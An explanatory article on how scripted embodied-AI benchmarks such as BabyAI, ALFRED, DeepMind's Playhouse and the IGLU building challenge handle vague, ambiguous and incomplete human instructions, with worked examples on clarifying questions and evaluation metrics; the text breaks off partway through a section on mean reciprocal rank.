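# Vague and incomplete human instructions that scripted embodied task sets leave out

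## How scripted tasks are built and what people leave out of instructions

Embodied AI is the study of agents that act through a physical or simulated body in an environment they can change. Much of the research takes place in simulated households, block-building worlds and video games, where software draws the scene and works out what happens when the agent moves or grabs something. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reviews thirteen of the field's public challenges, in which agents find their way through buildings, rearrange objects or carry out written instructions.

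In a scripted task, researchers or a program write the instruction and the success check in advance. A simulator records where everything is, so a program can create these tasks and check the results without human help. Agents are often trained on scripted tasks and then tested on others. Unlike scripted instructions, people's requests for help around the house leave out details that seem obvious, and they may change halfway through. It is hard to measure how well agents handle such requests, because an agent that brings the wrong mug may have misunderstood the request or just carried it out badly.

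### From template to success function

A task generator is a program that produces many scripted tasks by filling templates or combining goal conditions. For example, a researcher might write the template "put X next to Y" and the condition that X and Y must end up in neighbouring positions. The program lists the objects in the scene, picks a blue key for X and a green ball for Y, checks that they are not already neighbours, and prints "put the blue key next to the green ball". While the agent acts, a success function (code that checks whether the simulated world meets the task's goal) compares the positions of the key and the ball and reports success once they are neighbours.

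*BabyAI* (2018), by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, is set in a flat grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, doors and keys. A small grammar generates instructions to go to an object, pick one up, open a door or put one object next to another, and it can join these with "and", "then" and "after". It can produce 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions, and a verifier checks whether the agent's actions achieved the goal of the one it received. Human judges could not check instructions on that scale, which is the main reason for scripting.

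Some success functions are very short. In PointNav, a navigation challenge that Deitke and colleagues describe, the agent succeeds if it declares itself done within 0.2 metres of the goal coordinates and within 500 steps. Household tasks need more setup. *UniETP* (2026), a pipeline that generates tasks for several simulators, starts from hand-written templates, each with a goal schema and constraints on the starting scene. The program fills the template's slots from a knowledge base that lists what each kind of object can do and which objects can sensibly go in or on which others. It then sets up a random scene and adds any object that the task needs and the scene lacks. Finally, a language model is given the goal formula and writes the instruction.

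*Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) puts the whole task into a single record:

τ = (k, B, E, P₀, G, C, ℓ)

Here k is the interaction template, B the assignment of roles to particular objects, E the scene and the robot, P₀ the starting conditions, G the completion condition, C the limits on how the robot may act, and ℓ the instruction. If the program swaps one cup for another, it updates the conditions and the instruction to match, so ℓ and G refer to the same physical cup.

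A scripted goal is complete because the program starts with a goal formula, generates the instruction from it, and scores the agent against the same formula. A person also starts from something they want, but may not put all of it into words, and there is no formula to check for what they left out.

An instruction can state a complete goal and still leave out details. In *BabyAI*, "go to a red door" doesn't specify which one, but any red door counts, so the agent can pick one at random. Another instruction tells the agent to open a door without mentioning that a door in the maze needs a green key, so the goal is fixed but the agent has to work out how to reach it. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), which builds its tasks from 35 base templates, leaves out more. An instruction may tell the agent to switch everything off, and the agent has to look around to find out which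 appliances are on. The instruction still states the objective and its scope, and the designers keep the scene free of appliances that the instruction would cover but the scoring would not.

An agent can rely heavily on this completeness. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate each instruction into a list of conditions on objects. A search program then looks for actions that make every condition true, and stops when it finds them. The version built on a GPT model fully completed 85.1% of tasks in the familiar part of their household benchmark and 71.4% of those with unfamiliar objects. The method suits instructions that came from such a list. If a request left out a detail, the translated list would lack a condition or contain a guess, and the search would still stop once it had satisfied the list.

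### ALFRED: people describe what a planner did

In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) had people write the instructions only after a program had generated the demonstrations. They defined seven types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and filled in objects, destinations and rooms to get 2,685 combinations. For each combination, a planning program with complete knowledge of the scene found three sequences of actions from different starting positions, for a total of 8,055 demonstrations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote instructions for a "smart robot" to do the same. Each worker wrote one sentence for the overall goal and a separate instruction for every stage of the video, which produced 25,743 directives in all.

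Workers wrote the instructions, but the goals came from a planner. A worker had no need for a hot potato and was describing one that the planner had already heated. Other workers then compared the three directives for each demonstration and voted out any that described different actions. The rejected directives had the wrong object ("egg" for "potato") or the wrong direction, so the check brought the text closer to the planner's goal. The success function ignores the text. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", it accepts any heated slice on any counter top.

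Shridhar and colleagues call the one-sentence goals underspecified, and a model that received only those sentences completed 0.1% of the test tasks in familiar rooms. With the stage-by-stage instructions added, the same kind of model still completed only 2.1% in familiar rooms and 0.5% in new ones. Five people who worked from the full directives, with the same set of actions as the model, completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks in new rooms, so the directives contained the necessary information but the model could not use it. Some stages required little language. In familiar rooms, a version that received no text did the heating stage about as well as the version with text (87% against 85%, on a score that penalises detours), apparently because microwaves look similar across kitchens.

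### What people leave out

An underspecified instruction omits information needed to identify the speaker's goal. "Set the table" is underspecified if the agent doesn't know how many people are coming to dinner.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings in the situation where someone gives it, so ambiguity depends on the room as well as the wording. "Put the cup on the tray on the shelf" may mean that the cup now on the tray should go to the shelf, or that the cup should go onto a tray already on the shelf. If the kitchen's only tray is on the shelf and empty, only the second reading is possible.

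The instruction "Move the chair near the window" has only one reading, but it is vague because no exact distance separates "near" from "not near". A success function needs a cutoff. An automatic test in DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) sets it at one metre, and people who played that test without feedback passed only 65% of the time.

A listener needs facts about the speaker or the surroundings to work out the goal of a context-dependent instruction. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Can you bring me a cup?" Someone pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink probably means the dirty cup in the living room, while someone at the bathroom sink probably wants a clean one.

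A correction is a message that changes or repairs an instruction after the agent has begun to act. For example, someone says "put the plates in the cupboard" and then, when the agent is holding the first plate, "no, the blue ones go in the sideboard". A success function fixed at the start of the task would still check that the blue plates are in the cupboard.

These categories overlap. In a room with several mugs, "Bring me the mug" doesn't specify which one, so it has several readings, and knowing which mug the speaker normally uses may resolve the ambiguity.

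Min and colleagues suggest that people leave details out of instructions because they rely on common ground, the history, actions and surroundings that speaker and listener share. The speaker needs to supply only what common ground lacks, and listeners usually get the meaning right without asking. Spelling everything out also takes effort, and if an assistant demanded a full specification of every chore, its owner might find it easier to do the chore. Min and colleagues describe the language in earlier simulated tasks as artificially "complete" because the agent acts alone in an empty house. With no speaker present, there is no common ground to rely on.

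### Three mugs

Suppose three mugs are in view and a person says "bring me the mug". The agent has no information about which one the person means, so each is equally likely and a guess has a 1/3 chance of being right.

Now let the agent ask one clarifying question, a question meant to obtain missing information about the goal, and let it be a yes/no question about a single mug: "The red one?" With probability 1/3 the answer is yes and the agent is certain to succeed. With probability 2/3 the answer is no, two mugs remain, and a guess between them succeeds half the time. The total is

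1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Let V be the value of success and c the burden of the question on the person, in time and irritation. Guessing is worth V/3, and asking once before acting is worth 2V/3 − c. Asking is therefore better whenever c is less than V/3.

The threshold depends on how many questions the agent can ask, how many mugs there are, and what the agent knows about the person, so always asking is as poorly tuned as never asking. If the agent can ask a second time after a "no", it can always find the right one of three mugs, using 5/3 questions on average, and asking beats guessing as long as the penalty per question is below 2V/5. A single yes/no question helps less when there are more mugs. With n mugs it raises the chance of success from 1/n to 2/n, which is only from 10% to 20% when there are ten. A question also helps less when context already favors one mug. If the person chooses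 the red mug 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, one question raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%, so it is worth asking only if the penalty is less than V/20.

In a scripted version of the scene, the agent never has to work out which mug the person wants. If the template produces "bring the red mug", the agent knows which mug is right. If it produces "bring a mug" and the success function accepts any of the three, every choice is right. Asking about the goal doesn't help in either case, so an agent that learns only from such tasks has no reason to learn to ask, however many the generator produces.

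### Wording, information and reply

It is easy to say that a task set is "unrealistic" and leave it there. Three things may be absent, and they come apart: natural wording, missing information, and an instructor who can reply. (The instructor is whoever gives the instruction, and the agent is whoever acts on it.)

Wording is the easiest part of an instruction to measure. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, counted repeated instructions in collections that researchers use to train robots. RT-1, a large set of recordings of kitchen robots, has more than 3.7 million instructions but only 577 different ones. In ALFRED, 79.9% of the instructions are unique. Negation, as in "fetch the apple that is not rotten", appears in fewer than 1% of commands in the collections. These figures describe how people or programs phrased the commands,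 but not how much a listener would have to guess, since a language model could reword each of RT-1's 577 commands a hundred times without removing any detail.

A program that starts from a goal can still write an incomplete instruction if its designer leaves part of the goal out of the sentence. The program behind *Situated Instruction Following* chooses the goal first and then fills templates, as other task generators do. One template produces "Bring a cup to me", and the simulated speaker may add only that they will be in the bathroom, though the house has several. Most designers have put the whole goal in the instruction, since that keeps the check fair.

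Task sets also differ in whether the agent has a partner who replies. In *Situated Instruction Following*, the agent can follow and watch a simulated person who walks about, but it has no action for asking questions. *BabyAI* includes a bot that stands in for a human teacher and can suggest the next action, but its suggestions are about how to reach a goal the instruction already states. In TEACh, a collection of household chores, the partner can answer questions about the chore itself.

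An agent can fail because it has trouble with an instruction's wording or because the instruction leaves out information. If it can follow "put the mug in the sink" but fails on a paraphrase, the trouble is wording, and more varied training text may help. Paraphrases won't help an agent that picks at random among three identical-looking mugs, because the instruction doesn't specify which one. If nobody can answer a question and the room offers no clue, picking at random is the best the agent can do, and the highest success rate it can expect is one third.

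## DeepMind's Playhouse: agents trained on scripted rewards meet human instructions

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had people set each other tasks in a simulated house and trained agents on the recordings. In 2022 the team also trained an agent with automatic rewards on six scripted tasks, then tested it on instructions that people had typed. It did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on the typed instructions. The experiment doesn't establish that scripted training leaves an agent unable to handle unclear requests, because the agent had practised only six kinds of task and the team didn't measure how unclear the typed instructions were.

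### Setters and solvers

The team's first environment, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, was an L-shaped playroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), by Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, replaced it with the Playhouse, a group of adjoining rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. The software changes the layout, furniture and toys between episodes. Two players each steer a virtual robot that can walk, pick things up and type messages. One player, the setter, looks around and then gives an instruction or asks a question. The other, the solver, carries out the instruction or answers the question. An episode lasts five minutes, enough for about four tasks.

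Setters often worked from a prompt that gave only the type of task. The team worried that players left to themselves would settle into a few favourite activities and skip the simple ones, while a full script would have required researchers to foresee everything a person might ask for. For example, given the prompt "Ask the other player a question about the existence of an object", one setter asked whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture. In free-form episodes, setters chose the task themselves, within the general range of the prompts. One told the solver to take any object and knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled somewhere near the clock.

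Like the ALFRED workers, the setters who gave these instructions didn't need the tasks done. Some of the unclear wording also came from the researchers. When people later played with agents, the researchers added modifiers to the prompts. One was to use words like "near" and "far". Another was not to use the words "bed", "door" and "window", which pushes setters towards roundabout descriptions. Unlike the ALFRED workers, the setter was in the house with the solver, could watch what happened, and decided when to move on.

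The recordings amount to nearly three years of play and contain 778,808 different instructions. Setters' messages averaged about eight words and solvers' about two, and three quarters of the solvers' messages were no longer than two words. Two words are enough to ask "Which one?", but an agent that learned from these solvers would have seen little discussion of what an instruction meant.

### Six scripted probes

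To test agents quickly, the team wrote six scripted tasks called probes. In Go, Lift and Position, the solver has to go somewhere, pick up an object, or put one object near another. In Color, Count and Exist, it answers questions about what is in the house. For most of the project, the team used the probes' success functions only to test agents, not to reward them.

Even tasks this simple were hard to check. The designers of Lift had to decide how high an object must go, and whether the same height makes sense for a table. For Color, a solver might correctly call an object "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", but the program accepts only the answers its designers thought of. When the team later corrected the check for Count, scores moved by up to 30%. A low score on a probe could therefore result from a faulty check rather than a failure by the agent.

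Some of these difficulties come from vague words such as "near" and "blue", but a person watching can usually tell whether the result is acceptable. The team collected many such judgments and trained a network to predict them, as an alternative to scripted rewards.

### From imitation to a reward model

Training began with behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to reproduce the actions recorded from human players. At each time t the network receives everything the solver has seen and read so far, o≤t, and gives each possible action a probability π. Training reduces the loss

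L = −Σ ln π(aₜ | o≤t),

where aₜ is the action the human solver took and the sum runs over the recording. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11 to the loss, and if it gave 0.1, it adds 2.3. The agent also practised telling whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, which tied words to what was in view. The result was MIA, the Multimodal Interactive Agent. It succeeded in over 70% of tasks that people set it live, or 75% of the human success rate.

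A cloned agent copies people's clumsiness along with their skill, and its training loss doesn't measure whether the task got done. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, added that information. People played with the cloned agent as setters, and in some episodes a second person took over the robot when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Raters then watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or error. For the instruction to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark, while picking up something else earned a negative one. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

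The usual way to learn from human preferences is to show someone two attempts and ask which is better. Two Playhouse episodes can have different rooms, tasks and conversations, so a rater would have little basis for comparing them. The team compared two moments in the same episode instead. Its model is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B depends on the difference between their values:

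P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In the "inter-temporal" version, A and B are the same episode up to two different times. Let U(t) be the value that the network assigns to the episode up to time t, and take an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂. The loss depends on the marks between them:

- only positive marks: L = −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- only negative marks: L = −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
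- no marks: L = C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², where C is a constant weight

Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. Suppose the only mark is a positive one, at the moment the agent picks up the orange duck. If the network's value rises by 2 across that moment, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the value falls by 2, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the value up at the pick-up. The rule for unmarked stretches keeps the value roughly level elsewhere.

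The network also needed to connect the marks to the instruction, or it might have learned to reward any neat handling. The team therefore created artificial failures in about a third of episodes, chosen at random, by swapping in an instruction or a solver's message from another episode.

The trained network is a reward model, which scores an agent's behaviour in place of a success function. The reward at each step is the change in value,

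rₜ = U(t+1) − U(t),

and over an episode these rewards add up to the final value minus the starting value. The agent began as a copy of the cloned agent and then trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that brought more reward. It continued to imitate the human recordings at the same time.

Practising with live people would have been too slow, so the team used setter-replay. The software rebuilds the house from a recorded episode and replays the human setter's movements and messages step by step, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The agent can practise on real instructions, but only recorded ones, and the setter can't react if, for example, the agent asks which of two books to bring.

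In live tests the new agent succeeded in 89% of tasks, which the paper gives as 93% of the human success rate in one passage and 92% in another. It also finished tasks faster than the cloned agent and roughly doubled that agent's success on the Position probe, although it had received no reward from that probe's success function. The gains were larger for tasks involving movement than for tasks requiring a spoken answer, so much of the improvement may have come from better handling of objects rather than better interpretation of unclear requests.

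### The Standardised Test Suite

Live tests were the team's gold standard, but they were slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. The setters also choose what to ask, and the team observed that people give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. The team published no data on the size of this effect, but if it is substantial, live scores understate the gap between weak and strong agents.

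The Standardised Test Suite keeps the instructions the same for every agent. It works in four steps:

1. The software replays the start of a recorded episode and makes the agent's robot repeat what the original solver did.
2. At a chosen moment, for example when the instruction arrives, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. The setter does nothing from then on.
3. People watch the recording and mark success or failure.
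4. The agent's score is the share of its attempts that succeeded, with ten attempts at each scenario.

The first suite had 16 task categories with ten scenarios each. It took less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing needed.

The team tested whether the suite could stand in for live tests by comparing how different measures ranked its agents. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The suite's correlation with live tests was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted probes and 0.46 for log probability, which measures how well an agent predicts recorded human actions.

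Log probability is a weak measure here because it counts a wrongly predicted pause as much as a wrongly predicted grab, though the grab may decide the task, and solvers in the Playhouse recordings were idle for 69% of the time on average. In 2020 the team found that probes and human judges generally agreed about which agents were better, but expected them to agree less as tasks became more complex. By 2022 agents had improved, and the probes no longer reliably separated the better ones.

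The suite's advantage over the probes could be much smaller than the difference between the two reported figures. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about 19 agents, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the probes.

People did not score perfectly on the suite either. The average was about 73%, though experts came close to 100%. The team went through 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures:

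| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No attempt at the task | 25 |
| Clumsy or inattentive play | 19 |
| Ran out of time | 13 |
| Could not control the robot | 2 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |
| Rater was too strict | 15 |
| Ambiguity | 15 |

This category, which accounts for 15 of the 100 failures, is the closest thing to a count of ambiguity in the Playhouse papers. Most of these cases were disagreements about whether something was pink or off-white, or about how many objects there were when some were hard to see. The solver had not chosen the wrong one of several possible goals. Poor play accounted for 59 failures, so even among people a failed task was weak evidence of a misunderstood instruction.

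### The agent with scripted rewards

For the 2022 comparison, the team built a harder suite of 162 scenarios, chosen at random from games in which people were told to give the agent tasks they expected it to find difficult. Agents again had ten attempts at each scenario. The comparison included the cloned agent, the agent with the learned reward model, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the six probes, with their success functions as its reward.

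The scripted agent performed well on the probes but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The agent with the learned reward scored significantly higher than the cloned agent on the scenarios and also beat a cloned agent more than twice its size. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows all these scores in bar charts, without exact values.

The team took the result as a sign that scripted rewards are limited when the aim is natural interaction with people. It attributed the scripted agent's low score to such agents "presumably" being unable to generalise to the variety of human requests, but reported no experiment to test this. The agents differed in at least two ways. The scripted agent had a programmed reward and practised on six templates, while the other had a reward learned from human judgments and practised on many kinds of replayed human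 instructions. To separate the effect of the reward from that of task variety, the team could have trained a scripted agent on hundreds of varied tasks, or used the learned reward on the same six templates.

None of those six tasks covers arranging objects in a tower, row or shape, touching or pushing one thing with another, or bringing or handing something over. About 70 of the instructions listed in the paper's appendix, more than two in five, call for one of these actions. An agent that has practised only going, lifting and placing may still fail at "Build tower with tissue rolls", even though the instruction is clear.

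Two other results from the team suggest how much practice on a particular task mattered. In both, the agent improved without clearer instructions. MIA had trained on hundreds of thousands of human instructions, but it could not clear a table or shelf because the command "clear" did not appear in its data. After about an hour of human demonstrations, it came close to the best performance it would reach on the task. In a separate experiment on building towers, the team collected about 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent on them, and repeated the process with another 66,000. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people did on a suite of tower-building tasks.

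The team labels the scripted agent as a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, however, which suggests that it had also learned from the human recordings. If so, it had encountered requests for towers and rows, and intensive practice on the probes may have made it lose what it had learned about them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* similarly warns that someone could design an agent to do well on a single handling probe at the expense of everything else, including speech. An agent that specialised like this would do badly on other tasks whether a program or a person had written the six tasks it practised.

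Unfamiliar wording probably played a part too. A scripted Position task names both objects. One setter instead wrote "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object", so the agent had to work out that the first object was a hair dryer and the second was something to sit on. Others wrote "wardrode" for "wardrobe", or asked for the red object "which flies in the air". The published results give separate scores for instructions and questions, but no finer breakdown. Scores for scenarios where people requested a probe task in their own words would have been informative, because the scripted agent had the necessary motor skills.

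The ranking of the two agents probably doesn't depend much on the choice of difficult scenarios. The setters had been trying to trip up an agent trained by imitation, so the selection worked against the cloned agent at least as much as against the scripted one. But the suite is a poor guide to how the scripted agent would handle ordinary requests. The team ran into this problem with another agent, which had practised with an artificial setter instead of replayed human setters. That agent did as well as the one trained by setter-replay in live tests and on an older, easier suite, but significantly worse on the 162 hard scenarios. The paper reports no live test of the scripted agent. One caption describes the agent as struggling "when interacting with humans", but it refers to results from the recorded suite.

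These agents also belong to an earlier period of the field. The largest one in the 2022 comparison had 165 million parameters, and they learned language from the Playhouse recordings. The team named large models trained on internet data as a clear next step, and DeepMind later reused the Playhouse in its work on SIMA, an agent for video games. An agent that already knows English broadly might generalise much further from six templates than these agents did.

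### Where ambiguity could affect the score

Most of the 162 instructions are adequately specified. "Put any three objects in a row" explicitly leaves the choice to the agent. "Stand far from me" is vague, but an agent that crosses the room will satisfy almost anyone. A few are less clear. "Arrange 3 objects in ascending order rule" leaves out which property to order the objects by, and "Push the box with shoe" could mean using a shoe to push the box or pushing the box that has a shoe in it. "Hand over the plate?" is ambiguous only if there are several plates.

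Even where an instruction can be read in several ways, the suite may not penalise an agent for choosing the wrong one. The raters had not written the instructions and were watching a recording, so they could judge only whether the result fitted the words. In one episode in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted that. The setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, but the episode counted as a success.

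The same thing would happen with the three mugs. If a person asks for "the mug" and wants the red one, a rater who doesn't know this will probably accept any of the three. An agent that picks at random would then score close to 100%, although it brings the right mug only a third of the time. The reward model has the same limitation, since it learned from raters who were also watching recordings. Raters could judge a vague word like "near" because they could see the distance, but they couldn't see what the setter had in mind.

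The live tests in 2022 were better able to catch this kind of mistake, because the setters judged the agent's success themselves and knew what they had meant. The best agent failed 11% of tasks, and some of those failures may have been such misunderstandings. The team did not record how many live instructions had more than one reading, so misunderstandings can't be separated from dropped objects and wrong answers.

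The evaluations also did not measure clarifying questions, although the raters' guidelines encouraged them. In one example, the setter asks for the ball to go in the box, and the solver gets a positive mark for asking "The white or the red one?" The reward model could therefore have learned to favour sensible questions. During setter-replay, though, the agent would receive that reward without getting an answer, so it could not learn how to use one. In the test suite, the setter is inactive once the agent takes over, so a question only uses up time. Live setters could reply, and *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* lists clarifying questions among the things MIA does, but it does not report how often MIA asked them or whether the answers helped.

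Replayed corrections can also mislead the agent in training. Suppose a recorded solver picked up the wrong book and the setter typed "no, the blue one". If the agent has already picked up the blue book, the message still arrives at the recorded time and now seems to correct a mistake the agent didn't make. The team suggested replacing the recorded setter with a trained agent that could respond to the solver, and its artificial setter was a first attempt. This setter learned to imitate people giving instructions and asking questions, but the team published no measure of how well it answered questions or corrected mistakes.

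## The IGLU building challenge: unclear instructions between two partners

The Playhouse papers did not report how often agents asked clarifying questions. IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding, was a competition that aimed to produce agents that ask them. Researchers from Microsoft, Facebook, the University of Amsterdam and other institutions ran it in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They collected more than a thousand questions that people had asked about unclear building instructions. In 2022, some teams entered programs that predicted when a person would ask a question and which question they would ask. Others entered agents that built structures from instructions but could not ask questions. The building agents did so badly that unclear instructions can explain only a small part of their failures.

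### The Architect and the Builder

*Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-player game set in a world of coloured blocks modelled on the video game Minecraft. One player, the Architect, can see a target structure and types instructions to the other, the Builder, who has to build it without seeing it. The building zone is 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high, and the blocks come in six colours. The Architect watches the Builder work, and the Builder can ask a question when an instruction is unclear.

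The organisers took this game from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier published in 2019. The corpus contains 509 conversations from games that 40 volunteers played over three weeks. The organisers also modelled the game on the HCRC Map Task, an older collection of conversations in which one person guides another along a route.

*Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (Mehta, Teruel and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of one building game between two people. The Architect asks for a column five blocks tall "in about the middle", then for two more blocks at the top "to make a 7", and then for "a yellow 6". The Builder doesn't question the vague "about" and apparently needs no explanation of what a 7 looks like. But the Architect hasn't said where to put the 6, so the Builder asks "Where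 does the 6 start?" and learns that it goes behind the 7.

In the block world, a program can compare the Builder's work with the structure the Architect intended, even if the instruction would have allowed a different one. The Playhouse raters could judge only whether a result matched the wording of the instruction.

### A random builder wins in 2021

The organisers considered a Builder that asks questions too difficult for the first competition, so they left it out. Teams could enter an Architect, which wrote instructions, or a "silent" Builder, which read a human conversation and built without replying. No team's Architect beat the organisers' baseline.

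The winning silent Builder acted largely at random. Its team trained a classifier to pick out the colours mentioned in the conversation, and the agent usually chose blocks in those colours. Its completion score was 0.365, compared with 0.34 for the second-placed agent, whose team had trained a network to predict the whole target structure from the conversation. Three judges who watched pairs of videos without knowing which agent was which also preferred the winner, with an average vote rate of 0.88. Both agents were weak builders, so this preference is poor evidence that the winner understood its instructions.

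The 2021 scoring helped the random agent. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), in *IGLU 2022*, explain that the metric used the best match an agent reached at any step of an episode. An agent that kept placing and breaking blocks passed through many arrangements, so it could score well by chance. For 2022, the organisers scored only the structure standing at the end.

### Build for a minute, then describe it

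The organisers also wanted more data, but full games between two people were slow to collect. In *IDAT*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) report 127 completed games, which averaged 14 turns each and produced a total of 811 instructions and 126 clarifying questions.

To speed things up, the organisers reduced the game to a single exchange between two annotators on Mechanical Turk. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*, describe the procedure:

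1. The first annotator starts with a partly finished structure from an earlier game and builds whatever they like for one minute.
2. The same annotator then writes an instruction that describes what they did.
3. A second annotator reads the instruction and, if it seems clear, carries it out.
4. If it seems unclear, the second annotator marks it as such and types a clarifying question.

The exchange ends without a step for the first annotator to answer. As in ALFRED, the instruction was written after the actions, but here the person who wrote it had also chosen what to build.

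The organisers ended up with 8,136 instructions. Annotators marked 1,056 of them as unclear, or 12.98%, and wrote one question for each. Most questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. These are some of the published pairs, in a few cases with only the relevant part of the instruction:

| Instruction | What is missing | Question |
|---|---|---|
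| "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally." | Colour | "Which color blocks?" |
| "Destroy 2 purple blocks and then build 3 green blocks diagonally." | Which blocks | "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?" |
| "Facing South remove the rightmost purple block." | Which block | "Which one of the rightmost blocks should be removed?" |
| "Make a rectangle that is the width and height of the blue shape" | Direction | "Which side I need to make the rectangle is not clear" |
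| "facing north and purple green blocks will arrange on one by one." | Position | "Where would you like to place the purple and green blocks exactly?" |

The first instruction is underspecified in any scene because it doesn't give a colour. With six colours available and no other clue, a guess would be right one time in six. The third would be clear if only one purple block stood furthest to the right, but several apparently did, so the ambiguity came from the structure the annotator saw. The last is in broken English, and its reader may have had as much trouble with the wording as with the missing position. The 1,056 marks therefore cover several kinds of difficulty, including some that rewording would fix.

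Annotators also disagreed about which instructions were unclear. When three of them judged 100 randomly chosen instructions, their agreement was only "fair" on Krippendorff's measure. Mohanty and colleagues don't give the number, but "fair" usually means roughly 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators who both found an instruction unclear could also ask about different gaps in it. The competition still treated one annotator's judgment and one annotator's question as the correct answer.

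### Why 13% is not the rate of everyday ambiguity

The people who wrote these instructions tried hard to be clear. They knew a stranger would have to rebuild the structure, and *IGLU 2022* specifies that instructions should be "descriptive and sufficient" for that purpose. They had also just built it themselves, so they knew the details. They wrote an average of 18 words for each minute of building. Someone talking to a partner in their own kitchen can leave out much more.

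The organisers then removed instructions of fewer than five words as low quality. That makes sense for descriptions of a minute of building, but the filter would also have removed "Bring me the mug", which has four words.

Other features of the procedure could have pushed the rate up. The structures had no purpose from which an annotator could work out a missing colour. Asking may also have been quicker than building, since an annotator who marked an instruction unclear only had to type a question of about 12 words. However, the organisers did block annotators who kept submitting similar questions.

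A "clear" mark means only that the second annotator felt able to build. *IDAT* does not report how often the rebuilt structure matched the original, so some of the 87% may be instructions that the annotator confidently misunderstood.

In the full games, Builders asked 126 questions in response to 811 instructions, or about 16%. This is close to the other rate, 13%, but the Architects in these games were also describing an abstract structure to a stranger, and the organisers applied the same five-word minimum, so neither rate can be applied to a household.

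### Predicting when to ask

In 2022, the organisers ran a two-part track on clarifying questions. In the first part, a model had to predict whether the annotator had marked an instruction as unclear.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because the test set had 1,129 clear instructions and only 164 unclear ones. A model that called everything clear would be right 87% of the time without finding a single unclear instruction. The organisers used the F1 score instead, which combines two measures. For the unclear class, precision P is the share of the model's "unclear" predictions that are correct, and recall R is the share of the unclear instructions that it finds. Then

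F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The macro-average F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the unclear and clear classes. A model that calls every instruction clear gets 0.93 for the clear class and 0 for the unclear one, so its macro-average is only 0.47.

The top three teams averaged 0.76. A model would reach that score if, for example, it flagged 164 test instructions, of which annotators had found 95 unclear and 69 clear, and missed another 69 unclear ones. An agent that asked a question whenever it flagged an instruction would ask about roughly three in five of the unclear instructions, but more than two in five of its questions would seem unnecessary to the annotators.

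The winning teams improved only slightly on a simple baseline. Mohanty and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort clear instructions from unclear ones and reported an F1 of 0.732.

The disagreement among annotators makes it hard to know how much better a model could do, because a model that matched one annotator's judgments perfectly would still be wrong on some instructions by another's. After correction for chance, the model in the example above would agree with the recorded marks at about 0.5, which seems to be higher than the agreement among the annotators. The models may have learned patterns in the data that individual annotators don't share, such as a tendency for instructions without a colour word to draw a question. The estimate of human agreement may also be unreliable, because it came from a check of 100 instructions, only about 13 of which would have been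 marked unclear.

### Choosing the question

In the second part, models received an unclear instruction and ranked a pool of questions that people had written. The organisers chose ranking over having models write questions because there may be several good questions for one instruction, which makes newly written ones difficult to score.

The score was the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If a model places the annotator's actual question at position rankᵢ for instruction i, then over N instructions

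MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ.

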